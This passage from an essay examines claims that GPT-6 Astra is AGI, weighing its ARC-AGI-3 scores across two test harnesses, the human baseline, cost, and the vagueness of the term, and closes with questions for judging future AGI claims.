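To set the human standard described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level of each game, it took the median number of actions among the players who finished. Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The standard is higher than it may sound, because it leaves out everyone who gave up. Suppose 100 people try a level and 30 finish it, taking a median of 40 actions. A machine that needs 45 actions falls below the human standard, yet it has done better than the 70 people who never finished. ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that doesn't mean any one person can solve them all. On this test, the comparison with people therefore supports Brockman and Huang more strongly than one with the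 median member of the public would.

The comparison still covers only one kind of efficiency, the number of actions taken. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra needs fewer actions than people do, but it costs far more. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, while Astra's runs through the test cost between $17,000 and $50,000. Bach would also count the text a system learned from before the test, and people need far less of it.

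Ben Goertzel told Musser that he could do everything Astra did, only more slowly. His standard is one expert with as much time as he needs. By that standard, a machine that did a year of Goertzel's work in an afternoon would only equal him.

### What took the test

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model inputs, memory and tools during a test. To play a game, the model answers a long series of requests. With ARC Prize's standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that they fit within the model's input limit.

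| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores with the two harnesses, reached at different levels of effort. When both use maximum effort, the gap is about 36 points. The harness mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points.

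OpenAI used the higher figure on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, to say that the model "saturates" the test. The company had already argued for this kind of harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning.

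A model can't play a game without some harness to show it the board and pass on its moves, so there is no score for Astra alone. Both figures belong to combinations of a model and a harness, and The Next Web was therefore wrong to credit the harness alone in its headline. The philosophical question is which combination we mean by "Astra".

Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered a similar question about people in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for others, so it counts as part of his mind. Many philosophers disagree, but the example suggests asking what each part of a system contributes.

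The Provider Adapter contributes memory. The reasoning it preserves is Astra's own, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it supplies hints about the games. If a harness came with a ready-made program for solving mazes, some of the credit would belong to whoever wrote the program. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a third harness that let it write and run code. For one game, Astra wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for tracking moving guards. Astra wrote these tools itself, but the human participants couldn't write and run code, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

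Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because it lets Astra keep its train of thought between moves, as human players do. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same minimal help. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. This view has some merit, since knowing what to write down is also an ability.

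The same question arises when people credit a model with another system's achievements. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a different, more capable model produced the proof, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The Society was less strict about the imitation game, where it relied on results from earlier GPT models. A new model usually keeps its predecessor's abilities, but not always, as Astra's lower score on the economically weighted benchmark shows.

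### What the result shows about ability

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in capability but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people do has neither. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficiency in adapting, which are only part of human intelligence. The higher score does support the claim that Astra, with its reasoning preserved, can learn the rules of small unfamiliar games very well.

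Two months later, a single achievement led to bolder claims. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November and that all the main ones were successful, though the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised the problem as solved. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* quotes Musk as writing that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived".

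Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued for a similar view. He said that the hardest problems in nearly every other field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so a lack of intelligence no longer holds machines back. According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, he thinks the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". His argument depends on a single scale on which anyone who can solve the hardest problem can also solve the easier ones, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject that kind of scale. Dealing with the obstacles Wang lists is also a large part of what surgeons, engineers and managers are paid to do.

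Yann LeCun drew the opposite conclusion. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he objected that machines still can't drive in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours, and that robots can't match an eight-year-old. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. LeCun's examples count against Musk's claim if superintelligence includes physical skill, but most definitions of AGI discussed so far leave it out. It is also unclear which system either man was judging. Musk named no model, and the proof was the work of Claude and a professional mathematician who guided it.

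Inc. Russia reports that after these results, Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance that it will arrive by 2028 from 50% to 65%. So by his standard, it had not clearly arrived in September.

### Whether vagueness excuses the claim

The best general defence of Brockman and Huang is that a vague word can still have clear cases. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a region with disputed borders. The Midwest is an example. Brockman's interviewer begins by asking whether North Dakota, where Brockman grew up, is part of it, and he says it is. Others might disagree, but hardly anyone doubts that Iowa is in the Midwest or that Florida isn't. Likewise, people might disagree only about systems near the border of AGI, and a capable enough machine would be well inside it. Chen and his colleagues also reasoned from clear cases.

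This is a good answer to anyone who says that AGI can't exist because nobody can say exactly where it begins. Whether it also answers the objection about dividing and counting tasks depends on the kind of vagueness involved. The philosopher William Alston distinguished vagueness of degree from combinatory vagueness. "Tall" is vague in degree because height is a single scale with no exact point where tallness starts. "Religion" has combinatory vagueness because religions typically have gods, rituals, a moral code and sacred objects, but nobody can say which of these, or how many, a religion must have.

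If "AGI" were vague only in degree, people who disagreed about the threshold would still agree about which of two systems was closer to it, just as people who disagree about whether a man is tall can agree that his brother is taller. But which of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is closer depends on the benchmark. Astra is far ahead on ARC-AGI-3, level on the Intelligence Index and behind on the economically weighted benchmark. Moving the threshold would not settle which system is closer, because the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks.

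The defence still works against the task-counting objection in some cases. GPT-5's regrouped scores ranged from 47% to 69%, all well short of 100%, so the verdict that it was not AGI did not depend on the grouping. Similarly, a machine that did at least as well as people on every task, however finely evaluators divided the tasks, would be at least human-level under any weighting. Astra fits neither case, and progress alone may not settle the matter. A successor could become much better at mathematics without persuading anyone who thinks that driving or learning from little data is essential. Improvement at the things machines do worst is more likely to bring agreement.

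### Questions for the next claim

More claims have followed. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that its next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, as ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports. The same questions apply to his claim and to any other of this kind:

- What definition does the speaker have in mind, and did anyone publish it before the test?
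- Which tasks count, and would another reasonable way of dividing or weighting them change the verdict?
- Which people set the standard, and did they do the same tasks under similar conditions?
- What exactly took the test, including the settings, memory, tools and human help?
- What ability is the result evidence of, and what else could explain it?
- What result would have shown the claim to be false?

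"AGI has arrived" answers none of them. A claim based on ARC Prize's results could answer them all:

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 at maximum reasoning effort, with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median member of the public who finished the level. This is evidence that the model and harness together can learn small games with fixed rules in fewer actions than people typically need.
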